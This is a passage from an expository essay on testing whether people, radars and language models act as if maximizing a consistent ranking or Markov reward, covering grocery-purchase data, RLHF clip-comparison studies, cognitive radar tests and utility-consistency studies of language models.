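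The real data cover purchases of 375 grocery products, such as cereal, coffee and yogurt, by 494 American households between June 1991 and June 1993. Gauthier used a version prepared by Echenique, Lee and Shum, which groups the purchases into four-week periods. The efficiency index for a consistent ranking averaged 0.955. A similar index for exponential discounting averaged only 0.798, and no household scored above 0.956, so none passed exactly. On average, GARP violations accounted for about a fifth of the shortfall in the discounting index, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the further requirement that purchases at different dates fit one utility and one discount factor.

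The first score alone doesn't show that the households had a consistent ranking. If a household's total spending varies more than relative prices do, its budgets rarely cross, and even random purchases would score well. The low scores for discounting are more informative, but they could result from errors in the price data, which contain shelf prices even when a shopper paid less by using a coupon.

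To allow for this, Gauthier looked for the true prices closest to the recorded ones at which each household would pass, and rejected the model only if the required errors were implausibly large. He assumed errors with a standard deviation of 15 percent and set aside households that appeared to waste more than 15 percent of their spending. By this standard, 144 of the 494 households were consistent with exponential discounting.

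The test is lenient, so this is weak evidence that the 144 households discount exponentially. Their estimated discount factors are also far lower than economists usually assume. Gauthier compares them with an earlier estimate from yogurt purchases, a weekly factor of 0.98, or 0.35 over a year. Someone with that factor would value a treat a year from now at about a third of the same treat today. The households may be that impatient about groceries, but the estimates may also reflect something the model leaves out.

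### A sequential decision with a known reward

In the experiments above, participants' choices didn't change what they could choose later. In *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004) gave people a difficult problem in which earlier choices did change later options. Participants made a series of choices that affected both their immediate payoff and their chances of good payoffs later. They practiced first and then played for money.

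The researchers used a statistical method that groups people who follow similar rules and estimates how many groups there are. It found three, which they labeled "Near Rational", "Fatalist" and "Confused". People who did well in practice also tended to do well when playing for money, though some seemed to change their rule between the two.

The hypothesis is that people maximize a *known* Markov reward, the money they earn. The fatalists and the confused participants did this poorly, but they faced only one environment, so their behavior doesn't rule out that they had a reward of their own. Paying them only gives the experimenter a reason to doubt that they were maximizing something else.

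### Comparing clips of behavior

Researchers who train AI systems from human feedback often show people two short clips of behavior and ask which is better. They usually assume that people choose between the clips with probabilities given by a softmax over each clip's summed Markov rewards. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with a reward they knew. They taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of clips.

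*Regret*, which measures how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible, predicted the answers better than the sum of rewards did. In the original corridor, delivering a parcel from the dock earns 3 and patrolling from the junction earns 1, so someone who adds up rewards prefers the delivery clip. Someone who judges by regret is indifferent, because both actions are optimal in the states where they occur and both clips therefore have zero regret.

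This is compatible with a Markov reward. The regret of a clip is the discounted sum of the gaps V(s) − Q(s, a) along it, at least when transitions are certain. Each gap depends only on the current state and action, so the negative of the gap is itself a Markov reward. In the corridor, it is −2 for waiting at the dock and 0 otherwise. An observer who wrongly assumes that people add up rewards will find a reward that fits the answers perfectly, but it will be the negative of the gap, not the original reward.

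Knox and colleagues studied this confusion in a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023). The mistaken reward makes the same behavior optimal in the corridor where the observer learned it, but can give wrong predictions elsewhere. After the builders reroute the patrol loop to the dock, both exits lead to the same place. The true reward then makes the right turn strictly better, because that turn earns 1, while the mistaken reward makes the two turns tie.

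*Preference Transformer* (2023) challenged the Markov assumption more directly. Its model lets the reward at each step depend on everything earlier in the clip, and gives some steps more weight than others. On several robot control tasks with real human comparisons, agents trained on these rewards did better than agents trained on Markov rewards learned from the same comparisons. This could mean that people judge a clip by its history, as the painter judges the second shutter by the first.

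Later evidence weakens that conclusion. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) reports competitive results on similar benchmarks using a simpler method without history-dependent rewards. An agent's performance after training depends on network size, training method and the amount of data, as well as on whether the reward has the right form. To test the form, researchers would need comparisons that no Markov reward fits. For example, they could show people clips that combine the same steps in different ways and ask them to rank the clips, as the painter did with the four pairs of colors.

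In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that people's comparisons of clips fit a chosen preference model more closely when the experimenter displays the quantities the model uses, trains people to apply it, or rewords the question. None of these interventions changed the task's rewards. A comparison that appears to violate a Markov reward may therefore show only that people judged the clips differently than the researcher assumed.

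### Radars

Tests of this kind can also show whether a machine is optimizing when its designer won't say. For example, Krishnamurthy's test of a radar treats a drone's maneuvers as prices and checks for a preference ordering, that is, whether any utility that increases with each resource explains the radar's responses.

Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, consider an observer whose recordings contain noise, so that a radar that maximizes a utility perfectly may still appear to violate GARP. A test can then go wrong in two ways. It can reject a radar that is a maximizer, or it can accept one that isn't. Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose a test with a guaranteed limit on errors, though their abstract and introduction disagree about which kind of error the guarantee covers. We can derive a limit on wrongly rejecting a maximizer in a few steps:

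1. Write Afriat's inequalities for the recorded responses and relax each one by λ_t · Φ, where λ_t is the value of a unit of budget at observation t. Find the smallest Φ of zero or more for which a solution exists.
2. If the radar is a maximizer, its true responses satisfy the original inequalities. The noise changes each cost comparison by some amount. Let M be the largest of these changes. Relaxing the inequalities by Φ = M is then always enough, so the smallest Φ is at most M.
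3. If the observer knows how the noise is distributed, they can simulate M and find a threshold that it exceeds only 5 percent of the time.
4. The observer rejects the radar as a maximizer if the smallest Φ is above the threshold. For a true maximizer, this happens at most 5 percent of the time.

The argument sets no limit on the opposite error, which is passing a radar that isn't maximizing. If the noise is large, the threshold is high, and even a radar that responds at random will usually pass. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore present an algorithm that adjusts the drone's maneuvers to minimize the rate of this error while keeping wrongful rejections below a chosen rate. Adjusting the maneuvers serves the same purpose as choosing budgets that cross in an experiment on shoppers, except that the observer has to find the right maneuvers by trial and error.

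A radar that passes the GARP test behaves as if it had a utility over how it allocates its resources in each round. Passing doesn't establish that the radar maximizes a Markov reward over a sequence of rounds, because GARP allows curved utilities and the test treats each round as a separate choice.

### Language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong asked a GPT model from OpenAI to divide budgets in four areas: risky assets, payments at different dates, money for itself or someone else, and food. They scored the answers with GARP, so this was again a test of ordering. The model's choices were largely consistent in all four areas, and it scored higher than people who made the same decisions.

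The model's scores changed little when the researchers asked it to answer as people of different ages or sexes, but they did depend on the wording of the choices. It is hard to say what this means for our hypothesis, because it depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the budget, the model should choose the same bundle, or an equally good one, when the same budget is worded differently. If the state is the exact text the model receives, different wordings are different states, and a Markov reward can assign them whatever values fit the answers.

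In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested transitivity in a wider range of models. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and fitted a utility with random noise to the answers. The preferences of larger and more capable models contained fewer cycles, and a single utility predicted them better. The researchers also included lotteries and found that larger models came closer to valuing each one at the average utility of its prizes. This tests expected utility, so it bears on the linearity that a Markov reward requires.

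These experiments are cleaner in one respect than those on people or animals, because the experimenter can ask each question in a fresh conversation, so the model can't get tired or hungry, or remember its previous answer. But the questions forced the models to choose even when they may have had no preference. The models also only stated their choices, and the outcomes they chose never happened. A model might rank outcomes consistently when asked but not follow that ranking when it carries out a task. Results for models from 2023 and early 2025 may also not hold for current ones.

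### One reward in several environments

No published experiment seems to have taken the same person or machine through several environments and checked whether one Markov reward can explain all the choices. The nearest examples are field experiments in which researchers estimated a reward from a control group and used it to predict the behavior of a treatment group. These experiments compared different people, so they assumed that both groups had the same reward. They also assumed a particular distribution of payoff shocks. A prediction could have failed because either assumption was wrong.

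A direct test could run a mouse through the three boxes repeatedly, so that random choices are unlikely to pass. If the mouse tosses a coin in each box, there are eight equally likely patterns of choices, and only two of them (b, b, a and a, a, b) are incompatible with strict preferences under a single reward. It therefore passes a single round 75 percent of the time. If the experimenter runs it through the boxes twice and also requires the same choice each time it is in the same box, only 6 of the 64 possible patterns pass, or 9 percent. After a third round, the figure is about 1 percent.

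A mouse that is indifferent between everything would also choose at random, so failing this test refutes only strict preferences. The experimenter can use pellets to measure the strength of each preference. If the mouse repeatedly gives up a pellet to make choices that no single reward fits, the smallest possible loss grows with every round, and indifference no longer explains the choices. With a software agent, the experimenter could also restore the same memory before each choice. Any remaining inconsistency then couldn't come from hunger, learning or a change in the agent's reward, unless moving the agent to a new environment had changed that reward.
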